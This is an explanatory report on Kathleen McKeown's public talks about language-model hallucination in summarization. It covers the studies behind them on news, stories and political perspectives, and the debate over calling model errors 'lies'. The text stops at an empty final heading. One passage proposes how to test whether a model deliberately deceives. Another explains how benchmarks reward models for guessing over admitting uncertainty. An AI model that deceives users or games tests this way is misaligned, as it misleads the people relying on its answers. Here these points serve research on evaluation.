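# Kathleen McKeown's public talks on generative AI, misinformation and responsible generation

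## Who McKeown is and what records exist of her talks

Kathleen McKeown is a computer scientist at Columbia University who works on natural language processing, or how computers process human language. According to her curriculum vitae, she studied comparative literature at Brown University, earned a doctorate in computer and information science from the University of Pennsylvania in 1982, and joined Columbia's faculty the same year. She began with language generation, in which a computer composes its own sentences. Her early system TEXT answered questions in English about the structure of a database. She took up automatic summarization in the 1990s and later the analysis of social media, including a study with the social work scholar Desmond Patton of how gang-involved young people express grief on Twitter. She was the founding director of Columbia's Data Science Institute from July 2012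 to June 2017, according to Columbia Engineering's *Kathleen McKeown*, though her CV gives the end year as 2018. In 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in her field, gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award, crediting her 43-year career in generation, summarization and the analysis of social media (ACL, 2025).

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks the public was paying attention to a technology that McKeown's field had been building for years. Since then she has given at least fifteen talks and panel appearances, most of them about why such systems make false statements. Her emphasis may have shifted over those years from the accuracy of summaries to the effects of language models on society, but that conclusion depends a good deal on which records of the talks survive.

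### The terms she works with

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. To write, it assigns a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that could come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The same process can produce an essay, an answer or a summary, depending on the user's prompt. Developers add further training and search tools to make the output more accurate, but the basic process does not check whether a sentence is true or whether it matches the document it is supposed to summarize.

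An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new sentences. In the slides for her keynote *Addressing Large Language Models that Lie*, McKeown (2024) used a short chat to show the difference. Orion writes that he misses someone. Cordelia assumes he means a partner who cheated on him, and Orion explains that he means his rat, which died. The extractive summary joins fragments of Orion's messages. The abstractive summary is that Orion's rat died and he misses him, which is immediately clear to someone who hasn't read the chat.

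That readability brings a new risk, because a newly written sentence can contain a claim that the source lacks. Copied text avoids this risk but can still mislead. For example, an extract that stopped after Cordelia's message would suggest that Orion was left pining for a cheat.

A summary is faithful if the source text supports everything in it. McKeown's example in the same slides comes from boxing. In a news article, the former champion Lennox Lewis said that Wladimir Klitschko had "a chink in his armour" after losing to Tyson Fury, and that Anthony Joshua was now going after him. BART, a 2019 language model that researchers often adapted for summarizing, produced a fluent sentence that put the chink in Joshua's armour rather than Klitschko's.

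Factuality differs from faithfulness in that it measures whether a statement is true of the world, whatever the source text contains. For example, if the boxing article never gave Klitschko's nationality, a summary that called him Ukrainian would be true but unfaithful. A summary would be faithful but false if the article named the wrong winner of the Fury fight and the summary repeated the mistake. This second case matters for misinformation, meaning false or misleading content whether or not anyone intends to deceive, because a perfectly faithful summarizer passes on the falsehoods in its source. Better faithfulness, the main concern of McKeown's summarization lectures, therefore does not necessarily reduce misinformation.

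Hallucination is the common name for content that a model states as fact without support in its source text or in the world. Using one word for both kinds of failure is convenient but can cause confusion. Some researchers also dislike the word. In the lecture slides *Large Language Models and Factuality*, Anna Rogers (2025) objected that hallucination is an aberration in people, whereas a language model that produces such text is working as designed. McKeown's favourite word, "lie", has a similar weakness because lying implies an intention, and in her slides she immediately softens it to misrepresenting the truth.

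### Dating the talks

McKeown's CV of July 2025 is the main source for any list of her talks. It records invited talks and panels going back to 1981, but its most recent entries date from February 2024, so evidence of later talks comes from the hosts. She also left out a 2023 lecture at Santa Barbara and a February 2024 panel at her own university. The count of fifteen is therefore a minimum, and a talk's absence from the CV is poor evidence that it never happened. The CV places one talk at the "University of California at Boulder", surely a slip for Colorado, where she lists an earlier talk.

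Nine of the fifteen share the title "Addressing Large Language Models that Lie: Case Studies in Summarization". The earliest known of these was at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on Friday 21 April 2023 (UCSB, *Addressing Large Language Models that Lie*, 2023), less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The co-sponsors included the university's Center for Responsible Machine Learning and its Center for Information Technology and Society, so people concerned with the social side of AI were inviting her from the start, whatever her topic.

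The lecture at the University of Illinois is harder to date. It was a Donald B. Gillies Memorial Lecture, and the faculty host was the computer scientist Heng Ji. Neither the university's calendar entry nor the recording page for McKeown's *Addressing Large Language Models that Lie* gives a date, but the biography on both includes honours from 2023, which rules out an earlier year. The Illinois abstract matches, word for word, the one in the University of Edinburgh's *Addressing Large Language Models that Lie* (2024), for her Oberlander Memorial Lecture of 5 June 2024. The Santa Barbara abstract opens with a definition of text summarization, and the biography there mentions her role as an Amazon Scholar, which the Illinois and Edinburgh biographies omit. The Illinois lecture therefore probably came after the Santa Barbara one, and perhaps closer in time to the Edinburgh one, though this evidence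 is weak.

The hosts give more direct dates for the other talks missing from her CV. The programme in SouthNLP's *South NLP Symposium 2024* (2024) lists her keynote at Emory University in Atlanta on 5 April 2024, and Princeton University's *Hallucination in Text Summarization* lists her talk at Princeton on 4 April 2025. The Columbia panel was part of a symposium that the engineering school held with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at the university. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* (2024) gives the date, 20 February 2024, and Columbia Engineering's *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* lists the panelists. Tim Bernard (2024) wrote about the day for Tech Policy Press in *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse*, and Hangyu Fan (2024) wrote about it for Columbia Engineering. Underline's *Retrospective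 and Future Views* (2025) dates the award speech in Vienna to 30 July 2025, and McKeown (2026) published a version of the speech in a journal a year later, as *Retrospective and Future Views*.

In the table, "That Lie" stands for the title that nine of the talks share.

| Date | Title | Host or occasion | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 April 2023 | "That Lie" | University of California, Santa Barbara | Abstract from UCSB |
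| June 2023 | "That Lie" | IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence | Title in the CV of McKeown |
| July 2023 | "AI Chatbots: What can they do and how do they fail?" | Columbia Alumni Weekend | Title in the CV |
| July 2023 | "Art and AI" (panel) | Christie's auction house, New York | Title in the CV |
| September 2023 | "That Lie" | Northrop Grumman University Symposium | Title in the CV |
| October 2023 | "Recognizing Failures in the Successes of Large Language Modeling" | DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University (keynote at a workshop on agents and language models) | Title in the CV |
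| December 2023 | "That Lie" | Summarization workshop at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing | Title in the CV |
| February 2024 | "That Lie" | Capital One, a bank | Title in the CV |
| February 2024 | "That Lie" | University of Colorado Boulder | Title in the CV |
| 20 February 2024 | Panel on empirical and technological questions | Symposium on generative AI and free speech, Columbia | Programme from Columbia Engineering; reports by Bernard and Fan |
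| 5 April 2024 | "That Lie" (keynote) | South NLP Symposium, Emory University | Full slides by McKeown |
| 5 June 2024 | "That Lie" | University of Edinburgh | Abstract from the University of Edinburgh |
| 2023 or later | "That Lie" | University of Illinois | Abstract and recording from the University of Illinois |
| 4 April 2025 | "Hallucination in Text Summarization: From News to Narrative" | Princeton University | Abstract from Princeton University |
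| 30 July 2025 | "Retrospective and Future Views" (award speech) | Association for Computational Linguistics, Vienna | Recording with automatic transcript at Underline; published version by McKeown |

### How far each kind of record can be trusted

For eight of the fifteen talks, the only record is a title, which gives the occasion and subject but little else. The missing detail matters most for the alumni talk, the one most clearly meant for a general audience. Its title suggests that McKeown discussed how chatbots fail, but that could mean faulty summaries or threats to elections. The content of the DIMACS keynote is unclear for the same reason.

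Abstracts are better evidence, but a speaker writes them before the talk, so they show only what she planned to say. The ones here are in the first person, so McKeown presumably wrote them, but she reused them. The Illinois and Edinburgh abstracts are the same and the Santa Barbara one is very similar, so the three count as roughly one piece of evidence about her views. The Princeton abstract is more useful because she added that hallucination is less of a problem in summaries of a single news article than in summaries of short stories or of conflicting news accounts. A host's blurb can leave out this kind of detail. On its general events page, Princeton University mentions only that the problem varies across genres and tasks, not where it is worse.

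The sixty Emory slides are the fullest record of the repeated lecture. They include figures and the names of co-authors, but not what McKeown said while showing them. Many of the findings are joint work, and at least one, on flaws in a widely used set of news summaries, belongs entirely to other researchers, whom she credits. A number on a slide is therefore not necessarily her own finding. The slides also can't exactly match all nine talks with that title, because some of the work in them dates from 2024 and she can't have presented it in that form at Santa Barbara in April 2023.

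A recording is the best evidence of what a speaker said, including asides and answers to questions. Illinois posted a recording, and Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, lists the Vienna speech with an automatic transcript. Such transcripts tend to garble names and technical terms, so quotations from them need checking against the audio.

McKeown shared the panel with Alex Jaimes of the company Dataminr, Carl Vondrick of Columbia, Smaranda Muresan of Barnard College and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. Shih-Fu Chang, the dean of Columbia Engineering, moderated. When a reporter describes what "the panel" thought, that view cannot be attributed to McKeown or any other speaker in particular. McKeown also gave a short presentation that afternoon on a project with seed funding, and a careless reader could confuse this with her panel appearance. Bernard wrote as an outside reporter, and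 Fan wrote for one of the hosts.

University publicity generally deserves some caution. Bernadette Young's *A Linguist of Algorithms* (2025), a Columbia profile that followed the Vienna award, describes summarization as entirely unexplored when McKeown sent her first proposal on it to the National Science Foundation in 1997. But McKeown's CV shows that she was lecturing on computer-written summaries in 1995. The profile is more useful for the occasion and for direct quotations than for judgements of importance. The same caution applies to Columbia University's *Retrospective and Future Views*, which summarizes the award speech in two sentences in the university's words.

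McKeown describes the published version of that speech as a "rough transcript". It is the closest record here to her considered words, though a rough transcript may include changes made in the year between the speech and its printing. She also played videos in which her current students talked about where the field is heading, so a prediction in the text may be a student's rather than hers.

Interviews would help because an interviewer can ask about society directly, but searches found no press, podcast or broadcast interview with McKeown from after November 2022. Two undated interviews appear to predate ChatGPT: *Andrew Ng with Kathleen McKeown*, a conversation with the computer scientist and online teacher, and Amazon's *3 questions with Kathleen McKeown*, about how to control hallucinations in generated text. If the dating is right, she was discussing hallucination in public before most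 people had heard of it. In the Emory slides she also cites 2021 work she co-authored on invented names in summaries and on training models to be more faithful, so her talking about hallucination after 2022 doesn't indicate a change in emphasis.

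## What her lectures say about hallucination

Large language models produce text "far more fluent, coherent and relevant than was previously possible", McKeown wrote for her Edinburgh lecture, but they also "hallucinate facts out of thin air". She builds "Addressing Large Language Models that Lie" on these two claims and repeats them in nearly the same words in every surviving abstract. She calls hallucination a major new problem. Researchers had known about it for years, though, and McKeown remarks in her Emory slides that faithfulness "has been a problem for a while".

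The two claims are connected because errors are harder to see in good writing than in clumsy prose, which makes readers more careful. In the slides, McKeown makes the related point that long inputs and fluent outputs make summaries of stories difficult for people to evaluate.

In the slides, McKeown starts with what the models do well, including editing, changing the style of a text and answering questions. She then names three tasks where their truthfulness is in doubt: summarization, open-ended question answering and essay writing. Almost everything after that is about summarization. This is a sensible focus for a researcher because a summary, unlike most essays, comes with a source text to check it against. But the lecture therefore offers much less evidence about the chatbot answers that most of the public worries about.

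McKeown organizes the material around what kinds of errors models make, why they make them, and whether the latest models still do. In April 2024, she said that the latest models no longer made these errors with single news articles but still made them with stories and dialogue. She also describes remedies, such as cleaning the training data and choosing the most faithful of several candidate sentences. She warns that a remedy can appear to work only because the model has gone back to copying.

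### Three kinds of error

In the abstracts, McKeown distinguishes three kinds of error. A model may mix up facts from the input, add facts that aren't in the input or, "worse yet", generate false statements about the world.

Her slides use only two categories, which researchers call intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error is a mix-up, like BART's sentence that moved the chink in the armour from Klitschko to Joshua. To show an extrinsic error, she made up a summary in which President Joe Biden, who doesn't appear in the article, has the chink in his armour and is about to fight Klitschko for the title.

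The lists differ because a falsehood is a failure of factuality, while mix-ups and additions are failures of faithfulness. The categories therefore overlap. For example, the Biden sentence is both an addition and a falsehood.

A short news report, invented here for illustration, makes the differences easier to see:

> The ferry Marlin ran aground outside Port Ansel on Tuesday night. Lifeboats brought all 46 passengers ashore, and two went to hospital. The owner, Brannock Lines, blamed a steering fault. The harbourmaster said the captain had ignored a tide warning.

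Suppose that the report is accurate, that the Marlin dates from 1998 and that the police have arrested nobody.

| Summary | Error | Faithful to the report? | True of the world? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Marlin ran aground outside Port Ansel, and its owner blamed a steering fault. | None | Yes | Yes |
| The Marlin ran aground outside Port Ansel, and its owner said the captain had ignored a tide warning. | Mix-up | No | No |
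| The Marlin, a ferry dating from 1998, ran aground outside Port Ansel. | Addition that happens to be true | No | Yes |
| The Marlin ran aground outside Port Ansel, and police arrested the captain. | Falsehood (also an addition) | No | No |

The ferry's age is harmless and might even be useful. But a reader who has only the summary can't tell this true addition from the false arrest, because both sentences sound equally certain. Such additions are also rarely true. In her slides, McKeown cites a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues of models that summarized news, in which most hallucinations were extrinsic and about 90% of those were untrue.

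It isn't obvious that falsehoods are worse, as her "worse yet" implies. The mix-up in the table, which has the ferry company blaming its own captain, is just as false as the arrest and probably harder to catch, because every part of it comes from the report. *Entity-level factual consistency of abstractive text summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021), which McKeown co-wrote, proposed measures for a common failure in which a summary names people or places that the source doesn't contain. A check of this kind would flag Biden but pass the sentence about Joshua, whose name is in the article. A slogan from a tutorial at KDD 2023, a data-mining conference, has the same gap: "any reused token is one token not hallucinated" (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is true of additions, but a model can build a mix-up entirely out of reused words.

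Another error doesn't fit neatly into any of her categories. The summary "The captain ignored a tide warning" presents one side of a dispute as fact, because it omits that the report's last sentence attributes this claim to the harbourmaster. Omitting the source is a serious problem when sources disagree, though it matters little in most news stories.

### What changed between versions

In the abstract for her April 2023 talk at Santa Barbara, McKeown presents summarization as her subject from the first line. She lists kinds of text that researchers had tried to summarize, including medical documents, email, legal documents and chapters of novels, and credits language models with a new level of performance "in summarization". In the shared abstract for her Illinois and Edinburgh talks, she credits them with a new level of performance in generating "text of all kinds".

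The lecture probably wasn't any broader, despite how that sounds. The three errors in the shared abstract are still ones that models make "when summarizing an input document", and she still promises methods for summarization in a variety of genres. Only the claim about what models can do expanded. The Emory slides fit this reading, since they too start with language models in general and soon narrow to summaries.

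Smaller differences in wording are even weaker evidence that her views changed. At Santa Barbara in 2023, McKeown described models as "wholly" hallucinating facts. The word is missing from her 2024 Edinburgh abstract but back in the 2025 Princeton one, which looks more like reuse of old files than a change of mind.

McKeown's abstract for Princeton University keeps the three errors but adds the ranking by genre, in which hallucination is "less of a problem" for single news articles than for short stories or conflicting accounts of one event. The new title reflects this change and leaves out the word "lie".

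Most of the ranking was already in her Emory lecture a year earlier. One slide is headed "Single Document News Summarization is Solved", and the next lists harder cases, including novels, dialogue, long documents and sets of several documents. Her Edinburgh abstract, two months later, contained none of this. Someone who read only the abstracts would have thought she regarded hallucination as a general and unsolved problem, when she had already told the Emory audience that it was solved for the most studied kind of summary. The Princeton abstract adds the case of conflicting perspectives. Its language about news is also more cautious, since "less of a problem" is weaker than "solved", though an abstract is too short to show whether she had changed her view.

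### Why models invent things

In her slides, McKeown attributes hallucination mainly to bad training data. Developers of the older systems taught a model to summarize by showing it thousands of articles, each paired with a human-written summary. Training makes every word of that summary more probable, whether or not the article supports it. If many of the summaries give a ship's age when the article doesn't, the model learns to include an age when summarizing a shipping accident, and it makes up a plausible one when a new article doesn't give it.

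Other researchers had reached the same conclusion before ChatGPT. King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, found evidence that models hallucinate because they train on summaries that their sources don't support. Nan and colleagues found that just filtering the training data reduced the number of invented names, as one would expect if the data were the cause. The KDD tutorial, drawing on a 2022 survey, lists mismatched training data first among the causes, followed by facts that very large models have memorized. Memorized facts could explain additions that are true, since the Marlin's age may have appeared elsewhere in a model's training data.

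This explanation works less well for chatbots answering questions, because they often have no source text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a talk from November 2025, offers a more general one. A model can avoid false statements only if it can distinguish them from true ones, and for many facts it can't. If the Marlin's age appears at most once in the training text, "1998" and "2003" complete the sentence about equally well, and the model may produce the false one instead of answering "I don't know".

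The other step is that later training doesn't remove the habit, because developers tune their models to do well on standard tests, most of which penalize expressions of uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing the ferry's age correctly earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If the test instead deducts *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The model should then answer only when it is more than 50% sure if a mistake loses one point, or more than 75% sure if it loses three.

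In both explanations, the model does what its training rewarded. A summarizer rarely needs to write "I don't know", because it can leave the detail out, but ROUGE, the standard measure for scoring summaries, discourages that too. It counts how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. If the human summary gives the ferry's age, a model that guesses it correctly scores slightly higher than one that leaves it out.

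Neither explanation accounts well for mix-ups. The model that wrote about Joshua's armour had the right answer in its input, so it wasn't filling a gap or guessing at an obscure fact. The error seems closer to a misreading. Better data and better scoring may therefore reduce additions more than mix-ups, which is a reason to keep McKeown's categories separate even though they overlap.

### Whether "lie" is the right word

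Lying usually means saying something believed to be false in order to deceive someone. None of McKeown's three errors requires this. A model can misread an article, pad a summary or guess a date without aiming to mislead the reader, and bad data and badly designed tests explain errors, not deceit. The sentence about the ferry's age fits this definition even less, because it is true.

McKeown seems to know this. She softens "lie" to misrepresenting the truth, and she puts the word in quotation marks in her slides when she introduces the boxing example. She then gives the technical name, the faithfulness problem.

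There is still a reasonable case for using "lie" in a title. McKeown gave this lecture at a bank and at a defence contractor's symposium as well as at universities, and "the faithfulness problem" would have meant nothing to many of those listeners. A person who acts on a false summary also suffers the same harm whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Other speakers and publicists made the same choice. The abstract in Joy of Coding's *Why AI Lies, and do we care?* (2024) attributes invented facts to how developers train the models. Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you* is about the computer scientist Malihe Alikhani, whose complaint is that the models have a problem with certainty. Both titles, like McKeown's, use "lie", but the explanations that follow describe something else. Even King and colleagues, writing for specialists, called their method for reducing hallucinations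 Pinocchio.

The alternatives also have problems. The columnist in KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* prefers "hallucination" because people who hallucinate believe what they see and so aren't deceiving anyone. But he also argues that everything a language model writes is a hallucination and that most of it happens to be true, which is close to Rogers's reason for disliking the word. In *LLMs Are BS*, the NASA engineer Sarah Lehman describes the way models blend true and false statements as "BS", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. That term suits a chatbot guessing at a date well, but it is an odd description of a summarizer that misread one sentence about boxing.

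To show that a model lied, a researcher would need evidence that it had the right answer available and gave a different one because it would mislead. One approach is to ask a question neutrally, then ask it again in a setting where a false answer would be advantageous, and see whether the answer changes. Errors in summaries show neither that a model lied nor that models never deceive. Errors and deception also need different remedies. Penalizing wrong answers more than "I don't know" should make a model guess less, but it would do little to prevent deception when a model has the right answer available and an incentive to hide it.

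## The experiments behind the lectures

Five studies that McKeown co-wrote closely fit the genres in her abstract for Princeton University: single news articles, short stories and conflicting news accounts. The match is an inference from her abstracts that no recording or transcript confirms. The news study appeared as a preprint three months before her April 2023 talk in Santa Barbara. The two story studies followed in March and July 2024, and the first study of political disagreement in November 2024, which may be why conflicting accounts appear in the Princeton abstract but not in the earlier ones. The last study came out two months after the Princeton lecture, so she could only have presented it there as work in progress. McKeown is not the first author of any of the five.

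### News

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) investigated why language models had become good at summarizing news. They had ten models summarize 100 articles from each of two standard collections, one drawn from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other from the BBC. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, marked each summary as faithful or not and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

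Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, mattered more than model size. The largest original GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Given only an instruction, it produced summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles that scored 2.65 for coherence, while those from a tuned version about 500 times smaller scored 4.02. Judges marked 76% of the large model's summaries as faithful, against 99% for Instruct Davinci, its tuned counterpart. The experiment couldn't show which part of the tuning helped, and OpenAI hadn't published the details. Zhang and colleagues could only suggest possible explanations, such as better example summaries or training on people's preferences.

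The study also found a problem with the reference summaries that come with each article in the collections, against which researchers score a model's attempt. They are bullet points from the Daily Mail and CNN websites and the bold opening sentences of BBC stories, none of them written as proper summaries. The BBC sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article lacks. Judges found only 37% of the BBC references faithful to the article, a lower share than for almost every model tested.

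Bad references make automatic scores misleading. On the BBC articles, the correlation between ROUGE, the word-overlap score, and human judgments of faithfulness was −0.27, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly less faithful. When the researchers paid freelance writers for better references, the correlation became clearly positive. Giving a model bad references as examples can also make it less faithful. With just five of them, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness on BBC articles fell from 97% to 77%.

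McKeown and her co-authors had already worked on repairing such data. In 2021, Nan and colleagues described a filter that checked the names in each reference summary against the article before training and removed any summary sentence with a name the article lacked. The filter is less useful for newer models that summarize from an instruction, without special training on article-summary pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the best model's summaries with the freelancers'. Six judges compared 100 pairs without knowing which summary was whose, and overall they liked the two equally. But they barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that tests of single-article news summaries may be reaching their limits. McKeown went further in a later slide, where she called the problem solved.

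The faithfulness result on the slide needs two caveats. Instruct Davinci copied a lot, in stretches averaging twelve words compared with two for the freelancers, and a model that copies has fewer chances to make things up. The faithfulness scores also came from Mechanical Turk workers, and McKeown's later work on stories gives good reason to distrust their ratings.

### Stories

*Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models summarize fiction, which may mislead the reader on purpose or hint at facts that a news article would usually state outright. It used 25 stories from nine skilled writers who had never put them online, so neither the stories nor any analysis of them could have been in the models' training data. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarized every story, except for two that Claude refused. The writers graded the summaries of their own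 stories from 1 to 4 for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis.

They gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Llama was at a disadvantage because it couldn't take in a longer story whole and had to summarize it in pieces. Length made no clear difference for the other two, which struggled with meaning that the text only implied, especially about what characters did and felt. In one story, the line "The cold settled into me" implies that the narrator dies on a summit, but the summary had the narrator decide to stay there. All three models also did somewhat worse with unreliable narrators, though only ten stories had one.

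Using writers as judges is clever, and it saves time, since a writer needed five to ten minutes per story and the researchers needed 60 to 90. But writers know what they meant, including what they didn't write down, so some of the errors they marked may be fair readings of an ambiguous text. The study can't separate these from real errors. Also, four of the nine writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories.

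Most texts don't have an author available and willing to grade summaries, so *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested how well other readers judge them. It used 32 amateur stories from Reddit, most of them under a page long. Models from the GPT and Claude families wrote three summaries of each, 96 in all. Mechanical Turk workers judged 97% of the summaries faithful, compared with 64% for freelancers from Upwork and 45% for the researchers. These results make the 99% from the news study look less secure, although errors in news summaries are probably easier to spot.

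Next, three Upwork freelancers checked every sentence. They agreed with one another almost perfectly and found 35 unfaithful summaries. Researchers would normally treat those labels as the truth, but Subbiah and colleagues added judgments from three of the authors, who settled their disagreements through discussion, and from new freelancers, who checked possible errors that GPT-4 had flagged. After removing false alarms, they had 60 unfaithful summaries. The first three freelancers had missed 25 of these, and the authors had missed 17.

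Many of the missed errors are small. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but in the summary the first man does both. Only the readers with GPT-4's suggestions caught this. Such an error counts as much here as a wrong ending, so the result does not mean that 60 of the 96 summaries were seriously misleading.

Automatic checks did worse. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a method recognizes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches, so guessing scores about 50%. The best method overall, FABLES, splits a summary into separate claims and has GPT-4 check each one. It scored 67% against the freelancers' labels, close to the expert authors' 69%. Against the fuller labels, it scored 65% and the experts scored 86%, though those labels include everything the experts flagged, which raises their score.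 A researcher with only the freelancers' labels could have concluded that the software was as good as an expert.

Subbiah, then McKeown's doctoral student, led both story studies. She had earlier worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and both papers disclose her financial interest in the company, which made several of the models tested. In *Reading Subtext*, at least, the writers did the grading.

### Political disagreement

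The evidence on conflicting accounts is thinner. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2024) gave models a mixed set of about ten opinion passages on one American political topic and asked for a one-sentence summary of each side's argument. The passages weren't labeled as left or right. The 907 topics came from The Flip Side, which publishes such passages with a short summary of each side. The Knight First Amendment Institute helped fund the research.

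The test covered eleven models, from BART to GPT-4o. Six political science students graded a sample of summaries from three of the models, along with The Flip Side's own human-written ones, on five qualities. These included whether a summary got the side's stance and its strength right, and whether the passages supported the reasoning. GPT-4o's summaries scored higher than the human-written ones on all five, but they were about twice as long, which leaves more room for reasoning.

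Deas and McKeown nevertheless conclude that every model has difficulty summarizing the intended side faithfully. They base this largely on automatic scores. AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another, gave GPT-4o an average of 41 out of 100 for summaries of the left and 52 for the right, and most other models showed a similar gap. Neither summary in a pair about Attorney General William Barr had a noticeable error, yet AlignScore gave the left-wing one 0.8 and the right-wing one 94.4. Deas and McKeown suspect that the scoring models are politically biased. If they are right, the low scores are weak evidence that the summarizers are unfaithful.

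Their finding about position is more robust. Every model drew most heavily on whichever passage came first, although GPT-4o and the newest Llama did so less than the others. A summary that is faithful to the first passage can still misrepresent a side by leaving out everyone else on it, and checking for invented facts would not catch that omission.

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, began by testing the scores themselves. Graduate students marked the main points in 50 sets of passages, each from one side. The researchers then assembled 370 summaries from a known number of correct points and wrong ones, some borrowed from the other side and some reversed in meaning. They defined two measures:

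- Coverage is the number of correct points in the summary divided by the number of points in the passages.
- Faithfulness is the number of correct points in the summary divided by all the points in the summary.

Suppose one side makes five main points, and a summary of that side includes three of them plus one from the other side. The summary's coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and its faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75.

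Given two summaries of the same passages, AlignScore scored the more faithful one higher 77% of the time. ROUGE did so 71% of the time, and a language model that the researchers prompted to grade faithfulness did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This result doesn't rule out political bias in AlignScore, because a bias against the left would affect two summaries of the same left-wing passages about equally. AlignScore is therefore safer for comparing methods on the same texts than for comparing results between left-wing and right-wing texts.

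### Reranking

With those tests done, Ri and colleagues tried several ways of getting better summaries. Reranking, the simplest that worked, has three steps:

1. A small version of Llama 3.1 receives the passages, this time with labels for left and right, and writes nine one-sentence summaries of one side. The nine differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A different model, Qwen 2.5, reads each candidate alongside the passages and grades it from 1 to 5 for coverage and for faithfulness.
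3. The program keeps the candidate with the best grades and discards the other eight.

Llama itself doesn't change, but the researchers also tried adding preference tuning, which trains it further. They paired higher-graded candidates with lower-graded ones and trained Llama to make the better one more probable, then repeated the process with new candidates. This approach was attractive because nobody had to write example summaries, and no large collection of good ones exists for this task.

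Four political science undergraduates then picked out the points in the passages and in the summaries by hand, with 75 judgments for each method.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Unsupported points per summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One summary, no selection | 0.347 | 0.642 | 0.77 |
| Reranking | 0.410 | 0.673 | 0.74 |
| Reranking and preference tuning | 0.437 | 0.724 | 0.62 |

Reranking alone raised coverage by 18% and faithfulness by 5%. The larger improvement in faithfulness came only with the tuning, as did the gains the paper reports from automatic scores, about 12% in coverage and 8% in faithfulness.

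The last column matters most for hallucination, and reranking hardly changed it. Faithfulness here is a ratio, so it rises when a summary gains correct points even if the wrong ones stay, which seems to explain most of the increase. The grader is a likely reason. On the 370 test summaries, Qwen's faithfulness grade was higher for the more faithful of two summaries only 52% of the time, but higher for the one with better coverage 67% of the time. Qwen was instructed to look for omissions as well as errors, so it was partly grading coverage twice.

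Reranking also can't help when all nine candidates share a mistake. Still, it beat more elaborate alternatives, such as having several copies of a model debate the summary or one model revise its own draft. The chosen summaries copied slightly less than the ordinary ones, so reranking didn't win by copying, the false success McKeown warns about in her slides. These results come from one small model writing single sentences about American politics, and a stronger model might gain less.

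### Judging the output of newer models

Agreement among judges is poor evidence that they are right. The freelancers in the Reddit study agreed because they had overlooked the same things. Subbiah and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of judges and methods. Checking sentence by sentence gives few false alarms. Having a model suggest possible errors catches more of them, but people also accept suggested errors that aren't there, so someone has to review the results. If only one judge can be used, it should be a person who already knows the source, such as a story's author. For political texts, the nearest equivalent is someone who knows both sides' arguments.

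A summarization model should be tested on texts that are new to it and of the kind it will have to summarize. Instruct Davinci's near-perfect scores on news would have been a poor predictor of how GPT-4, a stronger model, did on short stories.

An automatic score is trustworthy only for the kind of comparison in which someone has checked it against human judgments. Deas and McKeown's measures of stance and intensity ranked three models in roughly the right order but barely correlated with the students' grades of individual summaries. They might help a developer choose a model, but not help a reader judge whether a particular summary is sound. Models also graded faithfulness more generously than the writers did. Claude 2.1 gave full marks to 85% of the story summaries, while the writers did so for 27%. GPT-4 gave full marks to 64% of its own summaries, while the writers did so for 44% of them.

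Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, so none of the error rates describes a leading model of late 2026. *FaithBench* (2024), in which experts labelled hallucinations in summaries by ten models from eight families, does not provide a current rate either. It deliberately collects cases that are hard for automatic detectors, so it is better for testing detectors than for measuring how often models make errors. Error rates may well have fallen a lot. In the Reddit study, the freelancers judged 36% of Claude 2's summaries faithful and 90% of Claude 3's, although the two models summarized different stories. Without newer measurements, it is unclear whether half of all story summaries would still contain an error, or whether models still favour the first passage they are given.

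The findings about judging should last longer, because the flaws in the BBC references don't depend on which model a researcher tests. Careless judging may also become a bigger problem as models improve. Among the unfaithful summaries that the Reddit freelancers found, the three older models produced nine with errors that all the freelancers caught and six with errors that one of them missed. For the three newer models, the numbers were five and fifteen.

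## What she has said about misinformation and society

McKeown's best-documented appearance on these subjects was at the symposium "Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse", held at Columbia on 20 February 2024. The organizers were worried about large volumes of disinformation and threats to elections, and asked how democracies could keep generative AI from distorting public debate. According to Columbia Engineering's programme, McKeown talked on stage with Dilek Hakkani-Tür of the University of Illinois after Hakkani-Tür's keynote on conversational AI, sat on the technical panel and presented a research project. The written reports of the symposium attribute only one remark to her.

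### The comparison with Wikipedia

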